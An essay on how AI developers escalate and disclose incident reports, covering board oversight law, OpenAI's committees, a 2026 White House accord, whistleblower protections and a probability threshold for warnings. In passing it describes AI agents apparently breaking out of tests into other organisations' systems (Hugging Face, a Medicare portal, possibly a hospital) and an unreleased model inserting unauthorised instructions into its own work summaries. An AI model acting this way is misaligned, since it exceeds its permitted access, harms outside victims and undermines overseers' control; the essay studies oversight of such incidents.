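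xAI's promise comes closest to reporting on suspicion, because an imminent threat is by definition one that hasn't yet caused the harm. It applies once xAI has "learned of" the threat. That phrase leaves the same gap as "confident" does in OpenAI's promise to Singapore.

An engineer at any of these companies could not tell from the policies in the table whom to phone on a Friday night, or how soon an executive must be told. The companies probably have internal plans that cover this, and they have reason to keep parts of them private, because an attacker could exploit a list of alert levels and staff contacts. It's harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing, for example, that a suspected intrusion into another organisation must be reported to a named executive role within two hours.

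### What directors must be told

The argument also rests on the legal duty that directors and officers already have to hear warnings. Delaware courts developed this duty in shareholder lawsuits, mostly after a company had suffered a disaster.

In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a system for bringing them information. In 2006, the state's Supreme Court said in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors can fail in this duty by making no effort to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings.

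*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more concrete. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder who sued alleged that managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that its managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was central to the company's business and the directors therefore needed their own system for overseeing it.

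Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors, and that the board treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The court let the main claim proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

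Directors usually work part-time and depend on executives for information. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge wrote that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and deal with serious warning signs there or report them upward. He added that a particularly grave sign might require an officer to speak up even if it lay outside that area. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem.

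An AI developer that does little besides train models resembles Blue Bell in that its business has one central safety risk. Its board would be wise to put incidents on its regular agenda, write down which reports must reach it between meetings, and keep minutes showing that directors discussed them. If the head of security hears that a model may be inside a hospital's computer systems, she should deal with the report or take it to someone who can. Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided such a case involving an AI developer yet, so this advice is inferred from cases in other industries.

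None of these rulings sets how likely an incident must be before a director hears of it, and a board may leave minor or doubtful reports to its staff. Liability requires bad faith, so an officer who honestly judges a log to be faulty and turns out to be wrong has probably not breached the duty. The engineer and her on-call colleagues are unlikely to be officers. If they don't pass a warning on, perhaps no officer had one to report, though an officer who made no attempt to build a reporting system might still be at fault.

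Shareholders have also struggled to win these lawsuits over cybersecurity. Hackers altered network software sold by SolarWinds and used it in 2020 to reach its customers' systems. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the altered version. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. It found the board's oversight poor but saw no bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the company had broken any law. If most AI breakouts fall outside the state reporting laws, shareholders could likewise find it harder to argue that directors ignored a breach of the law.

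Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a hospital whose systems a model has entered cannot sue to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But under Delaware's statute, this requirement gives those people no claim against the directors. Delaware's rulings also do not govern every developer, since xAI's parent company, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation.

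### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already has a board committee dedicated to safety, which Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly lacked. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Under the same agreement, the committee's chair does not sit on the for-profit company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions.

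The committee's powers are clearer than what information it will receive. OpenAI commits to showing it material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, including changes to the incident procedure, and publishes an explanation of them within 30 days. But Compliance decides whether to escalate a safety concern to the committee, so the directors might not see a report that a model has entered a hospital's systems.

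A second board may need the same information. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. An incident in Germany could therefore concern directors in Dublin as well as San Francisco. Unless the company decides in advance who informs each board, each could reasonably assume the other is dealing with it.

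### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company should have four layers under the accord: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

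The committee would "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It must also ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify. This is better than a board that hears only from the chief executive, because the auditor may include an awkward incident that managers leave out of their report.

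However, the accord sets no date or threshold for these reports. A committee could receive a detailed report every quarter and still first learn about a break-in from the press. The clause about fixing problems also concerns identified issues, and an unconfirmed report is not yet one.

Under the accord, an "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If its procedure is to tell nobody outside until an investigation is complete, an auditor could watch staff keep a hospital waiting for four weeks and correctly conclude that the procedure worked. The accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so audits of two companies may not be comparable.

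The signatories suggest that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and this has partly begun. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would provide for independent evaluation.

### Who checks the sorting

A developer that sorts its own reports chooses their category as well as their severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the wiki posts as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face case under its security procedures. A company that treats a false alarm as an incident pays for the lawyers and delays itself, but if it dismisses a real incident as a false alarm, the hospital may pay for most of the damage.

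Defenders of this position can reply that the developer also suffers when the truth comes out, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. This argument is good when the victim is likely to notice, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It is less convincing for the Medicare portal, where OpenAI discovered the access by reviewing its own records. The company could expect little punishment for overlooking an event that nobody else was likely to find.

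A more serious objection is that no outsider routinely checks which reports a developer has dismissed. OpenAI did work with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its account of the Hugging Face incident, and it gave METR and Redwood Research six days to study the agents' behaviour. But both reviews concerned an incident that was already public, and neither could show how many other reports staff had closed as harmless or whether they had been right to close them.

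An auditor could test the developer's sorting without taking over the first decision. For example, it could draw fifty closed reports at random, add every report that mentions another organisation's systems, and sort them again without seeing the developer's verdicts. The board would then know how often a competent outsider disagreed. Financial auditors similarly check a sample of a company's transactions after they are made. The accord allows such a test but doesn't require it.

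OpenAI fairly warns that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, but it could also publish how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track and how many it closed without disclosure. An attacker would learn little from these totals. Comparing companies by them could mislead, since a company with better monitoring will find more incidents, so they would be most useful for tracking one company's performance over time. OpenAI has already accepted the principle that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves", as it wrote in the post announcing the framework (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

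Critics also object that the commitments are voluntary, so a company that takes thirty business days instead of twelve faces little more than embarrassment. Supporters usually reply that voluntary rules can take effect sooner and cover more, as OpenAI's framework does. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report such cases to the US government.

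SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework, and California can fine it for a violation. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document, so the state could in principle penalise it for not following the incident procedure described there. In practice this would be difficult, because a promise to notify "appropriate internal teams" is so vague that it is very hard to break. The targets of 6 and 12 business days belong to a separate, voluntary framework. OpenAI could make them enforceable by moving them into the governance framework, but the risk of fines gives its lawyers a reason to keep that document vague.

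The argument from technical context is strongest when a report concerns only the developer's own systems. In another of the six cases, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had written unauthorised instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. No hospital or ministry could have done anything about that at the time, and a hasty message might only have confused them. The argument is weaker when someone outside can act, because a hospital's security chief can change a password without understanding the model's reasoning. Oversight by directors, auditors and courts may improve how the company sorts future reports, but it usually comes too late for the current one, as in Boeing's case, which settled three years after the first crash.

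## The case for channels that management does not control

The people who decide whether a report leaves an AI company may be the ones it would embarrass. An executive who approved a test has reason to hope that an alarming log from it is wrong, and a company lawyer may see a written warning mainly as evidence in a future lawsuit. Either can stop a report without lying, by asking for check after check until the matter no longer seems urgent.

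Supporters of independent channels want staff to have a protected route to directors and public authorities that they can use without anyone's permission. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's committee. Reuters' sources say colleagues resisted a wider investigation after the German wiki case, though OpenAI partly disputes this. If the sources are right, the investigators who wanted a wider investigation had few other ways to pursue it inside the company.

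Auditing a sample of closed reports would catch some of these cases, but only months later, and only if somebody had written the report down.

### Who and what SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees such a route. Its protections, which took effect on 1 January 2026, cover warnings to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly protect a public warning, even when the danger is imminent. The protection is therefore narrower than CalMatters (2025) suggested when it described the law as giving staff ways to "warn the rest of us if things go wrong".

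The main protections are for a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition ambiguous. It might cover only a few people on a safety team, or it might cover everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to a California legislative analysis. This is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

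Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that a catastrophic risk makes the company's activities a specific and substantial danger to people's health or safety, or that the company has violated the law's transparency and reporting rules.

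The law protects an employee who reports a danger even if a later investigation finds none, as long as she reasonably believed the danger existed when she reported it. Her belief needs some basis, such as a transcript or a test result.

The severity threshold is much harder to meet, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken the law, including SB 53. A web designer who learns that her company has concealed a reportable incident is therefore protected if she reports it, but she may have no protection if she sees a grave danger that breaks no law.

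### The anonymous process inside the company

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The subjects are the same, but the standard is lower, since the employee only has to believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response.

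LawAI notes that an employee whose belief is honest but not reasonable may use the anonymous process, but may have no retaliation claim under the new provisions if the company identifies and punishes her. Companies may often be able to identify who made a report. If only three people saw a log, for example, a report about it probably came from one of them, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from looking for the author.

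At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by one of them, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception helps an employee who accuses an executive of hiding an incident. But if an employee writes only that a model may be inside a hospital's network, she has accused nobody, so her report will go to all the officers, including any who had already decided to wait until Monday to look at the log.

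The quarterly timetable suits slow problems, such as a team that keeps skipping safety tests, but a report filed early in a quarter could wait months before directors see it. The law also doesn't say who must run the process, so a company could give it to its own lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. In an emergency, the attorney general is the more reliable choice for an employee who wants to bypass management.

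It is less clear what the attorney general would do next. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to step in when a company is creating a danger without breaking a law. The office may pass employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. A lawsuit is probably a greater deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation,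 which is up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

### Protections in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. The directive counts "reasonable suspicions" as information, and its preamble extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence.

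Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. An employee may instead report directly to an authority. The AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025. It takes anonymous reports in any official EU language, and its encrypted inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

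The directive sometimes protects public disclosure too. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists the main circumstances: the authorities or the company failed to act in time, the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, and something dangerous may not be a breach. If the AI Act doesn't apply to models in testing, as some lawyers argue, an employee who reports that a model escaped from a test may be reporting something lawful. The directive may still protect her, because the disagreement among lawyers could give her reasonable grounds to believe the law was broken. OpenAI promises protection in its appendix even where it is uncertain how a law applies. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels,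 but she would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect AI staff nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

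The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They would have to reasonably believe they were reporting either a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology or an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court if the department did not act. She could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The ban on waivers addresses a complaint in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former AI staff from coming forward.

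The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Several Democrats sponsored the bill, so somebody may well reintroduce it.

A different federal bill could remove state protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026 that combined whistleblower protection with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Its sponsors later split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, the override would apply to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It isn't clear whether SB 53's employment provisions would survive, so employees could lose state protection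 even if they gain federal protection.

### What is known about retaliation

There is little evidence on how well AI companies' channels work, and much of it concerns OpenAI, partly because it has published more about its channel than other developers have. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company's January 2026 policy at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI considered the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published.

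It also found that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly or permanently displayed notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all of these without saying so in the policy. But an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the policy, which gives her no way to appeal to the board's safety committee if she disagrees with the outcome. AIWI praised OpenAI for apparently not limiting its anonymous line to covered employees. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify someone who uses the line, although the content of a report may reveal who wrote it.

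AIWI warns staff that reporting inside a company may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases against companies under federal law, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. Because the research covers only retaliation cases, this figure by itself doesn't show how often people who report internally suffer retaliation, or whether internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator.

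If 950 of every 1,000 whistleblowers reported inside the company and 50 went to a regulator, and companies punished one in five people in each group, internal reporters would make up 95% of the victims even though everyone faced the same risk. The share of reporters who suffer retaliation is a more useful figure. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey of American workers, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. That is still a lot, but the survey relied on workers' own accounts and did not focus on AI companies.

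AIWI's legal reason for caution is stronger. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they reported only inside the company. SB 53 does protect covered employees who report to a superior, so this gap is smaller for safety staff in California.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The three then wrote an open letter to members of the board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, their main concern was that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety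 auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason.

Each researcher gave a different account of why they were dismissed, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak said a manager or other representative told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to study the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

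OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the response at length. The company said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not specify it. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

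Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Understanding AI observes that a company that had retaliated would have a strong reason to deny it. But a company with a genuine case might also keep the details private, as employers usually do. The remaining staff would see much the same thing either way, and some may decide to stay quiet. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalls that before his dismissal Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

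The case also reveals a gap in SB 53, which doesn't clearly protect a researcher who takes a concern to METR, because METR is a nonprofit and not a public authority. The researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. Concerns they raised with those directors and executives might count as protected reports, if they met the law's other conditions. A court could then require OpenAI to prove its reasons, which neither an open letter nor a company post can do.

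### Warnings that reached the board

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had earlier warned about the company's security. The Romanian news agency Mediafax relayed the report. Five people familiar with the matter said the concerns had reached executives and the board. Staff had complained that too many people could read internal documents, that some software tools had not had enough security checks, and that employees or outsiders could obtain confidential information. Much of the company's code was in one shared repository, where people could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work.

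OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems, that the repository doesn't contain its models' weights, and that it regularly checks its internal tools. In August it had moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source. It announced another round of security improvements after Reuters asked about the investigation.

If the sources are right, management did not completely block these warnings. They reached the top, and the problems continued for some time. A protected route can therefore deliver a warning without leading to a decision. The published account doesn't show whether the board weighed the risk and accepted it or relied on executives' assurances.

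In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that the Chinese authorities could get hold of the company's technology. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He later said that the company had reprimanded him for sharing a security memo with directors and had named the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising concerns. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* also cites a Washington Post report that an inquiry into Sam Altman, which ended in 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Without a confidential channel, even outside investigators may hear mainly from people who are comfortable speaking in front of management.

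### Leaks, missing context and grudges

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks of confidential information. Mediafax reports that in October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room used by executives. A safety report may contain details of a weapon or an unrepaired flaw, and people could be hurt if those details spread.

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, reply that lawmakers can design protections that don't expose trade secrets. In a separate commentary on California policy, LawAI recommends a designated government office that can handle sensitive reports securely. SB 53 partly follows this approach by protecting reports to a short list of recipients and exempting those reports from public-records requests. But it sets no confidentiality rules for the attorney general's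 channel, and officials can leak through carelessness as easily as employees can. Limiting who can read internal documents would also reduce leaks, but fewer employees would then be able to notice a danger.

Another objection is that an employee may lack relevant facts. She may not know that a test was designed to produce the behaviour that alarmed her, or that another team has already fixed the problem. OpenAI says it prefers ordinary discussion because of this need for context. An official who receives her report can ask the company for the missing facts, so the report doesn't have to be complete. But the official needs enough technical knowledge to ask the right questions, and LawAI warns that California's agencies will have to acquire it.

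Some employees will also present a personal grievance as a safety concern, perhaps to make themselves harder to dismiss. The belief standard excludes claims that the employee knows are false. Beyond that, the employee's motives matter less than the evidence, since an angry engineer's log may be as accurate as anyone else's. The EU directive's preamble treats motive as irrelevant to protection. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated misconduct, but an honest employer may find the clear-and-convincing standard burdensome to meet. Careful records of performance problems, made before any report, would reduce that burden.

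### An employee who is 30 per cent sure

Suppose an employee in California tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. Transcripts from an unreleased model seem to contain expert instructions for spreading a dangerous disease, but models often produce convincing nonsense. She thinks the instructions have a 30 per cent chance of working, and if they did, an attack could kill thousands. Her manager wants to release the model on Thursday and have specialists read the transcripts afterwards.

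| Rule | What she must believe | Is 30 per cent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's anonymous internal process | In good faith, that the information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk | Probably |
| SB 53's protection from retaliation | With reasonable cause, that the danger exists | Probably, if the estimate rests on evidence |
| California's general whistleblower law | With reasonable cause, that the company has broken a law | Only if she also has grounds to suspect a violation |
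| EU directive, if she worked in Europe | On reasonable grounds, that her information about a breach is true | Probably for a past breach, less clearly for a future one |
| Federal bill | Reasonably, that she is reporting a security weakness or an AI violation | Perhaps, but it is not yet law |
| OpenAI's policy, if she worked there | Reasonably, that the concern needs more attention | Yes, but she may not be able to enforce the policy in court |

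SB 53 does not say how likely a harm must be before an employee's report of it is protected. It protects reports of danger resulting from a *risk*, and a 30 per cent chance of thousands of deaths is a serious risk, whether or not the model's instructions turn out to work. A company might argue that an employee cannot believe in a danger she thinks is probably absent, but she can be quite sure that the risk exists even if she doubts that the harm will occur. This reading seems better, although the courts do not appear to have tested it. She would help her case by attaching the transcripts and giving her estimate, rather than claiming that the model can build a weapon.

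In Europe, the directive covers future breaches only if they are "very likely" to occur, and a 30 per cent chance does not meet that standard. But she may be nearly certain that the company is about to skip a risk assessment the AI Act requires, and she could report that instead.

Small changes to the facts would matter more than raising her estimate from 30 to 60 per cent. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not protect her. If she posted the transcripts online, she would probably lose its protection and might help an attacker.

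The engineer with the forty megabytes may also be in a weaker position, even if she becomes certain that a model entered the hospital's network, because an intrusion into one hospital may not amount to a catastrophic risk. She might do better to report that her company had failed to follow the incident procedure in its published safety framework. That failure would violate SB 53, and the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes it happened. If she worked at OpenAI, though, the procedure's vague promise to notify "appropriate internal teams" would give her little basis for claiming a violation.

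## How likely an incident must be before it is passed on

The employee who tests for biological weapons gives the model's instructions a 30 per cent chance of working. The engineer with the forty megabytes might put the chance that a model entered the hospital's network at 5 per cent. Whether either figure is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a prompt warning could prevent and how much trouble a mistaken one would cause. A simple rule compares the two. Pass the report on when

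p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the report is true, L is the loss someone avoids by hearing about a true incident now rather than after confirmation, and C is the harm a false alarm does, in the same units as L. An immediate warning saves p × L on average, so it is worth sending when p × L exceeds C. The lowest probability at which a report is worth passing on is therefore C ÷ L.

The four positions differ largely over these three quantities. People who would report on suspicion think L is usually large. Those who would confirm first worry about C and expect a short check to improve the estimate of p. Those who would let the developer sort the reports think its staff can estimate p best. Those who want a channel outside management suspect that managers count their own embarrassment as part of C.

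### The rule with invented figures

Suppose that warning the hospital on Friday night, rather than after the company has finished investigating, would save it 2,000 staff-hours of repairs. If the engineer tells her manager and is wrong, the manager and a few colleagues lose 20 hours between them, so the threshold for telling the manager is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1 per cent. A false alarm at the hospital takes up 500 hours of staff time, because staff disconnect machines and search their records, so the threshold for telling the hospital is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25 per cent.

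At 5 per cent, the engineer should tell her manager, since the warning saves 100 hours on average and takes 20. The company should not yet call the hospital, because the call would take 500 hours and save only 100 on average. On Saturday morning a colleague finds the same transfer in the firewall's record, which makes a logging error much less likely and raises the estimate to 40 per cent. A call would now save 800 hours on average, so the company should make it.

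L depends heavily on how long confirmation takes. If the engineer can settle the matter with a ten-minute phone call to a colleague, the hospital might lose only 5 staff-hours by waiting. The threshold for telling the manager before the call is then 20 ÷ 5, or 400 per cent, which no report can reach, so she should phone first. If confirmation takes four weeks, as in the Medicare case, nearly all the avoidable damage may happen in the meantime. The rule therefore justifies quick checks but gives little reason to wait for a complete account.

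C, the number of hours a false alarm takes up, depends on what the company asks the hospital to do. If it asks only that the hospital keep that night's network records and change one password, a false alarm might take up 40 hours instead of 500. The threshold then falls to 2 per cent, and the engineer's first estimate is high enough to justify a warning. The company may therefore be able to warn the hospital sooner by asking for less than by investigating for another day.

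### What the rule leaves out

The formula counts C even when the report is true, as if the hospital's precautions were wasted in either case. If C is counted only when the report is false, the rule becomes p × L > (1 − p) × C, and the threshold is C ÷ (L + C). The manager's threshold barely changes, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, but the hospital's falls from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. The simpler formula is good enough when the threshold is low, but it sets high thresholds slightly too high.

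A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't specify whose losses count. The hospital suffers most of L, while the AI company may suffer bad publicity and legal costs whether the report is true or false. If the company adds 1,500 hours for its own losses to the 500 at the hospital, C equals L and the threshold reaches 100 per cent. The company can then follow the rule and call no one until it is certain. The rule gives sensible answers only if the company leaves its own losses out of C, which managers may find hard.

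Staff-hours are also a poor measure of the harm from a death or a stolen model. If L is set very high for such events, the formula gives a threshold so low that staff would pass on almost anything. With an L of ten million hours and a C of 500, the threshold is 0.005 per cent, or one chance in 20,000. An engineer cannot tell a probability that small from one ten times larger. For the gravest events, a list of observable signs is probably more useful than a calculation.

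The rule also treats each report separately. In May, June and early July, different people at OpenAI saw a message board, unusual scanning and a compromised server. Someone who knew only about the scanning could reasonably have thought an incident unlikely, while someone who knew about all three might have thought it much more likely. Staff can connect weak reports only if somebody collects them, which is a reason to keep the internal threshold low.

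### What happens to 2,000 alerts

Even an accurate check can also pass on more false alarms than real incidents. Suppose a company's monitoring tools produce 2,000 alerts in a year, of which 20 concern real incidents. Staff run a check that catches 95 per cent of the real incidents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other alerts. They would pass on 19 real incidents and 99 false alarms.

| | Check passes on | Check drops | Total |
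|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Only 19 of the 118 alerts are real, or about 16 per cent. The check is good, but there were 99 times as many false alarms as real incidents before it was applied, so the 5 per cent of false alarms it lets through still outnumber the real incidents.

Whether 16 per cent is high enough depends on who receives the alerts. If managers spend 20 hours on each of the 118 alerts, they use 2,360 hours, and the 19 real warnings save 38,000. If outside organisations spend 500 hours on each, they use 59,000 hours for the same saving. So 16 per cent is above the 1 per cent threshold for managers but below the 25 per cent threshold for outside organisations.

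A second check of the same quality would pass on about 23 alerts, of which 18 (78 per cent) would be real. That is easily enough to justify calling an outsider. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, and two engineers reading the same faulty log may make the same one. A second check is more useful if it draws on other evidence, such as the firewall's record. Even then, it will delay the real warnings and wrongly reject one more of them.

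The arithmetic also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In practice the hundredth may do more than the first, because by then recipients have learned to ignore the alarms, which has been a problem in other industries.

### How sure reporters must be in other industries

Rules elsewhere set very different evidence thresholds.

| System | What a reporter needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
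| UK reports of drug side effects | Suspicion | – |
| US drug trials | Evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event | 15 days; 7 if unexpected and fatal or life-threatening |
| EU personal data breaches | Reasonable certainty that a breach occurred | 72 hours |
| EU essential services (NIS2) | Awareness of a significant incident, even if its cause is only suspected | 24 hours for a first warning |
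| US critical infrastructure (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| US listed companies | A decision that the incident is material to investors | Four business days |
| US nuclear plants | A preset plant condition, which leads operators to declare an emergency | One hour after the declaration |
| US confidential aviation reports | The reporter's own judgment | – |

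Nobody derived these thresholds from a formula, but some follow a similar logic. Doctors and patients in the UK can report a side effect without proving that a medicine caused it. *The Yellow Card scheme*, guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, says "only a suspicion is needed". A single mistaken report does little damage, because specialists look for patterns across many reports and nobody withdraws a drug over one report of a headache.

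A stock-market filing goes to everybody at once and can move the share price immediately. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that listed companies must file within four days of determining that an incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Deciding before reporting suits investors, who can't stop an attack by hearing about it early, but it would suit a hospital badly, because a hospital might be able to act on an early warning.

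Drug trials have a more demanding standard than the Yellow Card scheme. The American rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires a company to report a serious and unexpected reaction only if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. The rule gives three examples. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more cases may be enough if the event is otherwise uncommon among the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. Events that the patients' illness could easily explain count only if they happen more often in the group taking the drug than in a comparison group.

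An AI company could sort its alerts in much the same way. Another organisation's passwords among an agent's files are hard to explain innocently, so one case should be enough to pass on. Scanning alerts are expected during a test of hacking ability, so staff would compare their number with earlier runs before drawing a conclusion. That comparison might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, although outsiders don't know what a normal run looked like.

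Under the same rule, the 15-day deadline runs from when the company determines that the information qualifies for reporting. The 7-day deadline for unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions runs from when the company first receives the information, so a slow decision can't postpone the more urgent report. The rule also lets a company deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused harm.

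### Reasonable certainty and reasonable belief

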